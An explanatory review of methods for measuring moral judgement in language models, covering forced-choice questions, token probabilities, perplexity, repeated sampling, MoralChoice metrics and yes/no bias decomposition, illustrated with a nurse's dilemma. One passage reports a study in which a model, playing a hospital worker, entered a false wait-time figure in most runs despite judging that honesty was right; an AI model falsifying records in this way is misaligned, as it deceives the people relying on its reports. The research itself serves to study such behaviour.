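# Measuring moral reasoning in language models: from single-token answers to free text, steps and open-ended questions

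## Verdicts, reasons and the stages of a measurement

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a moral question, it writes an answer that often takes a side, such as that a lie was wrong or that a promise still holds. Researchers collect these judgements to find out which acts a model treats as right or wrong and how far it agrees with people. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes the usual instrument as a question with a fixed set of answers, where the chosen option becomes a number. This kind of question is called a *forced choice*. It takes few resources to run, and the numbers look comparable across models and languages. But it is less clear whether they capture what the model judged, and they leave out why it judged that way.

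Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague asks the nurse not to report the error. A model that answers "yes" to "Should the nurse report it?" has given a *verdict*, the conclusion of a moral judgement without the reasons for it. In a one-word answer, the model can't add that the nurse should warn the colleague first, or that the answer depends on how the hospital treats honest mistakes.

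### From predicting labels to asking for judgements

The early large datasets were used to train or test models to predict human moral judgements. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. To exclude real dilemmas, they had several workers relabel each example and discarded those with low agreement. A model did well if it reproduced the human labels. A year later Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Given "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi replied that it was bad. On examples it had not seen, it predicted the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose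 model of the day. Other researchers then began to question models much as a pollster questions people. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research lab's overview of the field, gives the example of MoralChoice, a 2023 set of 1,367 scenarios that includes both clear and ambiguous cases.

The change made the procedure more important. When a case has a human label, a misread answer at least counts as an error, and someone may look for the cause. An ambiguous case has no correct label to check against, so a misread "yes" is taken for the model's opinion.

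### How a model arrives at a reply

A model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". Given all the text so far, the model computes a *token probability* for every token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. Suppose the text describes the nurse's case and ends with "Should the nurse report the error? Answer yes or no." The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread over thousands of other tokens, including openings such as "It" (as in "It depends").

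To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each token's probability taken given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here the question is part of the preceding text. The software can always choose the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, or draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. With the figures above, about seven in ten sampled replies would open with "Yes" and two with "No". A researcher who samples only one reply may therefore get the less likely answer.

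A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and in the example the odds of "Yes" over "No" are 3.5 to 1. At T = 0.7 they become about 6 to 1. The share of "yes" replies in a sample therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

Many current models also write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before the final reply. Some companies show users only a summary of it. The trace matters for measurement because each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. The probability of "Yes" straight after the question and its probability after three hundred words about patient safety are different quantities, and "Yes" may be the more likely answer in one case and "No" in the other.

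*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used both kinds of reading on open models. To learn what a model judged right, it asked which option a person in a story should choose and why, and read the answer only after the model had reasoned in free text. To learn what the model would do in that person's place, it asked for an immediate single-letter answer, repeated the request 32 times at a temperature of 0.7, and saved the full set of probabilities at the letter's position.

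### What goes into a judgement besides the verdict

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) breaks moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing the considerations where they conflict, and recommending a reasonable action that is consistent with the weighing.

In the nurse's case, the relevant facts include the wrong dose, the lack of harm and the request for silence, but probably not the day of the week. A fact becomes a consideration once somebody sees why it matters. The lack of harm matters because it was luck. The next patient may be harmed, and a hospital cannot fix a fault it never hears about. The request for silence matters because the nurse owes a colleague some loyalty, and perhaps because the colleague could lose their job if the nurse reports the error. Weighing means deciding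 how much the safety of later patients counts against the harm to the colleague. The recommendation should then follow from that weighing. A model that finds patient safety decisive but advises silence has failed at the last step, even if its list of considerations is good.

The bare answer "report it" is equally consistent with a model that did all of this and with one that did none of it and produced the phrase because stories about hospital errors tend to end that way. This is why philosophers separate moral performance from moral competence. A verdict can also make two models look more different than they are. A yes/no question can record them as opposites even if they identify the same facts, raise the same considerations and differ only in how much weight they give loyalty.

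*Position* (2026), a review of existing methods, distinguishes between whether a model's outputs reflect human values, in the sense of broad priorities, and whether the model can identify and correctly apply the principles that turn those values into a judgement on a particular case. It finds that prior work has largely addressed the first question.

### Elicitation, reply and readout

Any measurement of a model's moral judgement passes through three stages. *Elicitation* covers the wording of the question and the form of answer it allows. Then comes the reply itself, which depends on the model and on settings such as temperature or the amount of reasoning. The *readout* is the rule that turns the reply, or the probabilities behind it, into a recorded judgement. A complete procedure of elicitation and readout is a *protocol*. (Huang and colleagues use "readout" more widely, for the question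 form, the answer constraint and the reading together.)

A researcher can change one stage of a measurement while holding the others fixed. Huang and colleagues did this with 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to as many as 105 short moral stories. In one comparison they changed only the question, asking either a plain one ("Was what Finn did wrong?") or a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). The model answered in a free sentence, and the same judge, a second language model, coded what each sentence asserted. The researchers then correlated the two sets of story scores for every model in every language. The median correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, so the negative wording hardly changed the judgements.

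Changing only the readout distorted the results far more. This time the replies had to open with "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues read each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having the judge code the whole sentence. The two readings correlated at 0.99 after plain questions but only 0.67 after negative ones. After negative questions, they also contradicted each other in an average of 31.3% of the replies where both gave a definite answer.

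The nurse's case shows how that can happen. Asked "Is it not wrong for the nurse to stay silent?", a model may write "Yes, that is not wrong." A rule that takes "yes" to affirm "wrong" counts this reply as a condemnation, while anyone who reads the whole sentence sees an approval. The disagreement comes entirely from how the reply is read. The judge could be at fault, but native readers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies that Huang and colleagues had them check.

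The middle stage can also vary on its own. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put the same dilemmas to ten models under different reasoning settings. Raising Claude Opus 5 to maximum reasoning changed its measured *stance* (the side a model takes and how strongly, apart from effects of the answer format) by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. This result covers one model on a set of well-known dilemmas, and other models may not be as steady.

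The nurse's case can go through quite different protocols:

| Form | Question | Reply allowed | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Should the nurse report the error? Answer yes or no. | One word | Count "yes" as "report", or compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Rating | How acceptable is it to report the error, from 0 to 10? And to stay silent? | A number for each | Divide both by 10 and subtract |
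| Free text | What should the nurse do? | A few sentences | A person or a second model codes the decision as "report", "stay silent" or "no clear commitment" |
| Stepwise | Which facts matter? Why? How do they weigh against each other? What should the nurse do? | An answer at each step | Score each step separately |
| Advice | I'm a nurse. A colleague got a dose wrong, the patient is fine, and now I'm supposed to keep quiet. What do I do? | Anything, including a question back | Code the recommendation, score the considerations against a list, or both |

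The rating row follows the logic of Huang's measure. If a model rates reporting 8 and silence 3, its stance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 towards reporting. A model that rates both at 5 has a stance of zero, which a single yes/no answer cannot show. The free-text row is also based partly on Huang, who had a separate model transcribe each stated decision and kept a category for replies that didn't commit to a decision.

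Further down the table, the replies contain more of the reasoning and the readout gets harder. Counting a "yes" takes little judgement. When asked for advice, the model might ask whether the hospital punishes people for honest mistakes. That may be the best reply of all, but it contains no verdict, so somebody has to decide what to record.

### Advice and action

The last row of the table is also the closest to ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations with the company's Claude models. About 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, and more than three-quarters fell under health, career, relationships or money. The classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so the nurse's question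 would probably have gone under career, and the ethics label likely misses much moral advice.

Some people knowingly seek moral advice from chatbots. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) asked 695 people in the United States how often they do this, and found that more religious people were more open to it. Users can take away much more than a yes or a no. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes long exchanges in which users asked "am I doing the right thing" and then adopted the AI's moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. A test that records only verdicts would miss most of that influence.

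Models can also work as *agents* that send messages, run software and make entries in records, so the response under study may be an action. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) places a model in scripted situations, such as a developing chemical leak, where it must either make a single tool call (a command to outside software) or wait for a human. Waiting also has consequences, so the model cannot avoid the choice by hedging.

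A model may act against its own moral judgment. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on a figure below 30. When asked as an observer, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true number. When it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

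Part of this gap could come from the method, because the model reasoned before it judged but answered with only a letter when it acted. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson ran matching scenarios without the temptation, using the same two answer formats. The model contradicted itself less often in those scenarios, so the difference in format cannot easily explain all the contradictions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same underlying Llama weights, showed no detectable gap.

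## Reading a moral judgement from answer options and token probabilities

Reblitz-Richardson's single-letter answers came from a forced choice. *QSTN* (2025) presents a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models and covers two ways to get a number from a forced-choice question without free text. In the first, the model writes one of the listed options, either because the instructions ask for one or because the software blocks every other word. In the second, the software reads the probability the model gives each option, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

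### Three numbers for the same question

Suppose a researcher gives a model the nurse's case and asks what the nurse should do, with the options "A. Report it" and "B. Say nothing to anyone". The researcher could use at least three numbers to measure the model's leaning towards reporting.

A popular choice is the *first-token probability*. The software takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply, ignores all other tokens and rescales the two so that they add up to one:

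p(report) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the result is 0.75.

A researcher can also score the whole text of each option. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the chance that the model would write exactly those words, but the product shrinks with every extra token, which favours short options. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, use *perplexity* instead, which adjusts for length. For an option of k tokens it is

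perplexity = (P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁))^(−1/k)

Low perplexity means the words were, on average, easy to predict. Shen and colleagues take the inverse of each option's perplexity and rescale these values so they add up to one.

Adjusting for length can change which answer the model appears to prefer. Suppose the two tokens of "Report it" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the four tokens of "Say nothing to anyone" have 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.22, which gives reporting 65% of the total. With inverse perplexity, which adjusts for length, the scores are 0.63 and 0.68, and silence leads with 52%. The longer phrase gains because its last words are easy to predict once it has begun, which is unrelated to the moral question about the nurse.

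Scoring whole answers also works for graded options. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) gives the example of whether the death penalty is justifiable, with the answers "never justifiable", "neutral" and "justifiable". It gives each answer a value between −1 and 1, rescales the likelihoods over the candidate answers, and averages the values using the rescaled likelihoods as weights.

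The third number is the *share of repeated samples* that give each option when the researcher asks the same question N times. If every reply starts with "A" or "B" and the temperature is 1, this share approaches the first-token probability as N grows. Small samples can miss a minority answer. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7.

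### MoralChoice

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) turned repeated sampling into a full statistical method. Their survey, MoralChoice, consists of short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, such as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

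GPT-4 wrote the clear cases from ten moral rules, such as "do not deceive". Three annotators judged each case, and the researchers dropped any that a majority found ambiguous. For the hard cases, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 drafts in the same style, and manually removed duplicates and incoherent examples.

The quantity they wanted to know is the *action likelihood*. A model can choose reporting by writing "A", "I'd report it" or "The nurse should tell someone", so the likelihood of an action a in scenario x is the total probability of all replies s that mean a:

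p(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every reply s that means a

There are too many possible replies to list, because their number grows exponentially with length, and the APIs for GPT-4 and Anthropic's claude-v1.3 did not provide token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore sampled replies at a temperature of 1, matched each to an action using fixed rules, and used the share of replies for each action to estimate its probability.

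They also wanted a result that did not depend on one way of asking. Three question templates, each with the two actions in both orders, gave six forms of every scenario. The researchers drew ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, or 60 and 30 replies per scenario. Averaging over the forms gives the *marginal action likelihood*:

p(a | all forms) = (1/6) × Σ p(a | form)

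The researcher chooses to weight the question forms equally. Scherrer and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish how often real users would ask in each form, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

They measured uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the two actions. With base-2 logarithms, which fit the figures in the paper, entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same action and 1 if it splits evenly between the two. An 80/20 split gives about 0.7.

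A high entropy in the marginal likelihood can come from a model that finds the case hard or from one that changes its answer with the wording. Two further measures help to tell these apart. QF-E is the average entropy within each question form. QF-C, for question-form consistency, measures how close the forms are to their common average p̄:

QF-C = 1 − (1/6) × Σ KL(p_form ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), a measure of how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose two models answer the nurse's case as follows:

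| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing "report" | 0.5 in all six forms | 0.9 in three forms, 0.1 in three |
| Marginal action likelihood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal entropy | 1 | 1 |
| QF-E | 1 | 0.47 |
| QF-C | 1 | 0.47 |

The averages in the second and third rows are identical, but the model in the second row is undecided for every question form, while the model in the third row is fairly sure each time and reverses its answer when the form changes. The marginal entropy equals QF-E, which measures doubt within forms, plus (1 − QF-C), which measures disagreement between them. Scherrer and colleagues warn that a model like the one in the third row is hard to interpret, since it seems to hold a definite belief that depends on the phrasing.

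Their treatment of invalid replies also affects the result. They excluded these replies, and if a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, they entered 0.5. A model that refused every time would look the same as one that gave both options equal probability. To limit the problem, they instructed models that refused to answer not to say that a language model cannot answer moral questions, and they reported the rate of invalid answers separately.

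The 28 models, now dated, ranged from Google's flan-t5-small, with 80 million parameters, to the 2023 version of GPT-4. Most chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action in some clear scenarios, often about sport or games, such as faking a foul in basketball. In the ambiguous scenarios, seven models, most of them large commercial ones, favoured one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair, and all four preferred refusing to help the dying mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these shared leanings, but did not test this.

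### Logit differences

When a researcher has access to the probabilities, there is no need to sample. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied three open models of seven to eight billion parameters with questions that ended "is this action acceptable?". Some questions first mentioned a social rule and others the outcomes for the people involved. Shi measured each judgement with a *logit difference*, the log of the summed probability of four approving tokens minus the log of the sum for four disapproving ones:

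ΔLD = log(P("Acceptable") + P("acceptable") + P("Yes") + P("yes")) − log(P("Unacceptable") + P("unacceptable") + P("No") + P("no"))

A positive value means that the model leans towards "acceptable". For the nurse, the question might be "Is it acceptable for the nurse to stay silent?", with these invented probabilities for the next token:

| Approving token | Probability | Disapproving token | Probability |
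|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.24 | No | 0.20 |
| yes | 0.02 | no | 0.02 |
| Acceptable | 0.03 | Unacceptable | 0.17 |
| acceptable | 0.01 | unacceptable | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.30 | Sum | 0.40 |

The remaining 0.30 belongs to other tokens, such as "It" or "The". Normalising over the eight answer tokens gives 0.30 / 0.70, or a 43% probability for "acceptable". The logit difference (ΔLD) is log(0.30) − log(0.40) = −0.29 with natural logarithms. The normalised probability equals 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔLD)), so the two figures contain the same information on differently spaced scales.

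That difference matters near the ends of the scale. In Shi's benchmark data, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the examples, so even a real change in the model may move that probability by only a few hundredths. Suppose the approving sum rises from 0.02 to 0.06 while the disapproving sum falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The probability of approval rises by only four percentage points, but the logit difference rises by 1.14. If the approving sum instead rose from 0.48 to 0.52 while the disapproving sum fell from 0.52 to 0.48, the logit difference would rise by only 0.16.

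The logarithm makes small shifts visible, but they may be too small to change an answer. Shi added a vector to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to push it from rule-based towards consequence-based framing. On rule-framed questions where the benchmark label was permissive, the logit difference rose by 2.0 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds of approval by about 7.6. Yet steering along this direction raised overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%. In many cases the model had favoured one answer so strongly that even a large shift in the odds did not change its verdict.

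### Where the reading breaks

A token probability measures the chance of a particular string, and one judgement can begin with many strings. In the nurse table, a researcher who counted only "Yes" and "No" would compare 0.24 with 0.20 and record a 55% leaning towards "acceptable". Counting all eight tokens reverses the verdict, because much of the probability of disapproval is on "Unacceptable". This competition between surface forms lowers the score of whichever judgement can be worded in more ways. A longer list of tokens reduces the problem, but Shi's eight still exclude openings such as "Never" and "Absolutely".

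Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two versions could change the top answer on more than half of the questions. They counted both versions in their own experiments.

Rescaling also hides how much probability the listed tokens hold in total. If the approving tokens in the nurse's case summed to 0.003 and the disapproving ones to 0.004, the normalised probability would again be 43% and the logit difference −0.29, but the model would almost never start its reply with any of these words. It might instead refuse, or ask how the hospital treats honest mistakes. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to label the moral content of texts, rescales over the answer tokens "0" and "1" when these are among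 the most probable tokens. This at least requires the answers to be likely. Reporting the total probability of the listed tokens next to the result would be more informative.

Some researchers try to increase the total probability of the answer options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares ways of getting closed answers from models that play survey respondents. One method starts the model's reply with "My answer is", which makes an option a likely next word. Another restricts the vocabulary to the options, which guarantees a usable answer. Both methods influence answers to moral dilemmas because they prevent the model from saying that it depends.

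The probabilities may also be unavailable. Chen and colleagues could not use their method with DeepSeek-V3 because the model's official service did not fully support it, and Shen and colleagues left out closed models such as ChatGPT for a similar reason. Commercial services still rarely expose the probabilities of answer options, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. A recent exception is the *decision model*, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that this kind of model returns only a choice or score with probabilities, not text.

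### When the first token and the text disagree

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.2, "B" 0.1 and "I" 0.6 as its first token. A first-token reading records A, because A is more probable than B. But the model will probably start with "I" and may go on to write "I think the best answer is B."

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option label a model rates most probable as its first token differs from the answer in its full reply. They gave six open models 414 questions from US opinion polls, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. A specially trained classifier identified the answer in each full reply with 99% accuracy. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the label and the written answer disagreed on 66.2% of the items for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Telling a model to start with a single letter reduced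 the mismatch in most cases but did not remove it.

Refusals caused a good part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer as many as 51.4% of the poll questions. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but the first-token reading still produced answers to score. This is a serious failure for moral research, because the procedure attributes verdicts to a model that refused to give any.

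MMLU questions have correct answers, so they also show which method better reflects a model's ability. The same small model scored 41.0% when Wang and colleagues used its text and 34.9% when they used its first token. The larger the mismatch between the two, the more the first-token method tended to understate a model's ability.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that text answers were also more stable when the researchers altered the questions. In the only model they tested where both readings gave the same answers, the two were about equally stable. These findings are a strong reason to check the text, but their exact rates apply to small, early chat models. In the 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, the opening word and the whole sentence gave nearly the same result after plain questions, so researchers can no longer safely assume a large mismatch.

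### When the model reasons first

Reasoning before the answer changes what the probability refers to. If r is the reasoning trace, the probability of recommending "report" in the nurse's case is an average over all the traces the model might write:

P(report | case) = Σ P(r | case) × P(report | case, r)

Suppose eight out of ten traces conclude that the nurse should report the error, and the model then gives "A", the option for reporting, a probability of 0.99. After the other two traces, which conclude the opposite, it gives "A" a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of "A" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.80, but a researcher who reads the token probability after a single trace will record either 0.99 or 0.02. The model looks certain in both cases because the token probability mostly measures whether the letter will match the conclusion the model has already written.

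A model's uncertainty appears in the differences between its reasoning traces. To measure it, researchers have to sample the complete reply many times, with new reasoning each time, and count the final answers. This also works when a company shows only a summary of the trace. With many open models, researchers can still read the first-token probabilities straight after the question, but these measure only the answer the model would give without reasoning.

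In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models with human respondents from five countries on the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. The results differed significantly depending on whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step, and whether decoding was greedy or used sampling. These choices could lead a study to overestimate or underestimate how closely a model's values resembled people's. The survey questions were about values in general, so the size of the effect may differ for moral dilemmas.

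### Why researchers still use constrained answers

Reading a judgement this way has considerable practical advantages. One pass through an open model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while MoralChoice needed 30 or 60 replies for each scenario. No second model has to interpret the answer, so a judge model's moral biases cannot affect the data. Probabilities also show how strongly a model favours an answer. With greedy decoding, a model writes "yes" whether that word has a probability of 0.99 or only 0.51, against 0.49 for "no", and only the probabilities show that the second answer was nearly "no".

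Other researchers can also repeat the measurement on an open model if they use the same weights, text and software settings. Hosted models are less predictable, even at a temperature of zero. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at that temperature produced 80 different texts. The runs became identical only with software that removed the influence of other requests in the same batch. Comparisons between models may still hold despite some of this noise. In Didenko and colleagues' forced-choice test of twenty models, the ranking remained stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

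Shen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ways to read a model's answer. They asked open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, and read the answers from the option token, the perplexity of the whole option and ten sampled texts. They then changed the prompt style, reversed the order of the option labels or replaced the letters with numbers, none of which should affect a model's values.

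Perplexity was the most stable of the three methods on average. Sampled text had no consistent advantage over token probabilities when the prompt changed, contrary to what *Look at the Text* would suggest. It was more stable than token probabilities in the Llama and Qwen families when the order or labels of the options changed. Results from all three methods still varied a great deal, especially with smaller models. Only part of the questionnaire concerns ethics, so the ranking may not hold for dilemmas like the nurse's.

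Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a method because, as Shen and colleagues note, a procedure that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative. They also tested whether the measured values matched the models' ratings of concrete actions. In one scenario for a question about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the model rated two responses, agreeing and looking for an assisted living facility. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios, and the researchers did not check all of them by hand. The correlation between values and ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3 in most cases, and it was absent or negative for some smaller models. For two of the Qwen models, sampled text gave the highest correlation, about 0.4, so the most stable method was not always the one that best matched a model's ratings of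 particular actions.

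## Separating the judgement from habits of answering

A model can give the same answer to two opposite questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A model that answers "no" to both has advised you both to stay and to leave. A researcher who asked only one of the questions would record a clear verdict and miss the contradiction.

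Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The models and 285 people in the United States first responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and to nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The researchers then rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions for an experiment with 474 new participants. After that, they used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

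For the Reddit cases, Cheung and colleagues asked about both a behaviour and its opposite. Reversing the question changed the answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, 404 Media reports. The models tended to answer "no".

The models also preferred to leave things as they were, which psychologists call *omission bias*. In questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

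Omission bias is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer "no". If the question is whether to leave the call, answering "no" also means doing nothing. Asking whether to stay on the call separates the two, because a model with omission bias should then answer "yes".

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, does not separate omission bias from a habit of answering "no". It turns ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios into 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one question the friend waits for your instruction, and in the other they will go ahead unless you stop them. The benchmark counts "no" to both questions as omission bias, and the rate ranged from 6.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. But "no" means inaction in every question, so a model that merely tended to answer "no"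 would also be counted as biased. The pairs are also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Averaged over eight models, the rate was about 30% in these pairs and 17% in a random sample of all the valid pairs.

Chat training may cause both biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and only the chatbot version showed the biases strongly. According to Dolan, neither the model before chat training nor Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had the same problem. This evidence comes from one model family.

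### Three choices in one word

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you approve of reporting the error? Answer only with yes or no", and the model writes "no". The answer could reflect a judgement against reporting, a tendency to write "no" or a tendency to pick the last option in the instruction. Reversing the question can show that something besides the judgement affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the cause.

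The order of the options can determine a model's answer. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation 1,030 times with "strongly conservative" as the last option, and it chose that option in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal", now the last option, in 99.3% of runs.

Huang designed a set of questions to separate these influences. The questions cover 20 dilemmas, most of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Between June and August 2026, Huang put the questions to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, counting each reasoning setting separately.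 The study made 1.35 million requests, each in a fresh conversation.

The basic unit is a *flip pair*, two questions that pose the same decision but swap the answer each course requires. For the nurse's case, the pair could be "Do you approve of reporting the error?" and "Do you oppose reporting the error?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours reporting when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability that it does so when this takes a "no". On a scale from −1 to +1, where zero is an even split, these become 2p₊ − 1 and 2p₋ − 1. Each can be written as a part z that stays the same in both questions and a part b that changes sign:

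2p₊ − 1 = z + b

2p₋ − 1 = z − b

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives the stance. Subtracting them and halving gives the bias:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

A positive b is a pull towards "yes", and a negative b is one towards "no". Suppose the model says "yes" to the approve question with probability 0.40 and "no" to the oppose question with probability 0.90. Then z = 0.40 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.30 and b = 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50. The model leans moderately towards reporting, and its pull towards "no" is half as strong as it could be. A researcher who asked only the approve question would conclude that the model leans towards silence.

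The model in this example says "yes" to 40% of the approve questions and 10% of the oppose questions. The difference is 0.30, which is the stance again. Treating this difference in "yes" rates as bias would be a mistake, because it measures the model's opinion.

The formulas also limit what averaging can repair. Since no probability can exceed one, the sizes of z and b can't add up to more than one. If the bias b is −0.91, the size of the stance z can be at most 0.09, so a strong opinion will look weak.

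### Word and position

In the example, the instruction said "yes or no" both times. Huang also asked every question with "no or yes". A pull towards the word "no" has the same effect in both orders. A pull towards the last option favours "no" in the usual order and "yes" in the other, so its contribution to b changes sign. If b₁ is the bias with "yes" first and b₂ the bias with "no" first, the two pulls are:

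word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

Together they add up to b₁, the bias that a researcher would find by reversing the question but always writing "yes or no".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest bias of this kind in the study, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a tendency to answer "no" and −0.21 from a tendency to choose the last option. These tendencies add up when the options are given as "yes or no". When the same dilemmas are given with "no or yes", they partly cancel, and the bias shrinks to about −0.49.

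The word term is still ambiguous, because answering "no" both uses a particular word and rejects what the question proposes. A model's bias might be toward the word itself or toward rejecting, and yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish the two.

### Letters in place of words

To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters. The instruction might say to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, or the other way round. With approve and oppose questions, this gives four combinations. For the nurse's case, a model with only one influence on its answers would respond as follows:

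| Question about reporting | Meaning of the letters | Model that favours reporting | Model drawn to the letter A | Model drawn to affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Do you approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
| Do you oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Do you oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

Any two of the last three columns match in exactly two of the four rows, so the full set makes it possible to tell these influences apart. Huang used each combination in both orders, making eight forms, to separate the effect of position as well. Huang calls the tendency to affirm, regardless of what the question proposes, *verdict attachment*. It does not imply flattery, because no user has expressed a view for the model to agree with.

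Three of the models without extra reasoning show how different the results can be:

| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

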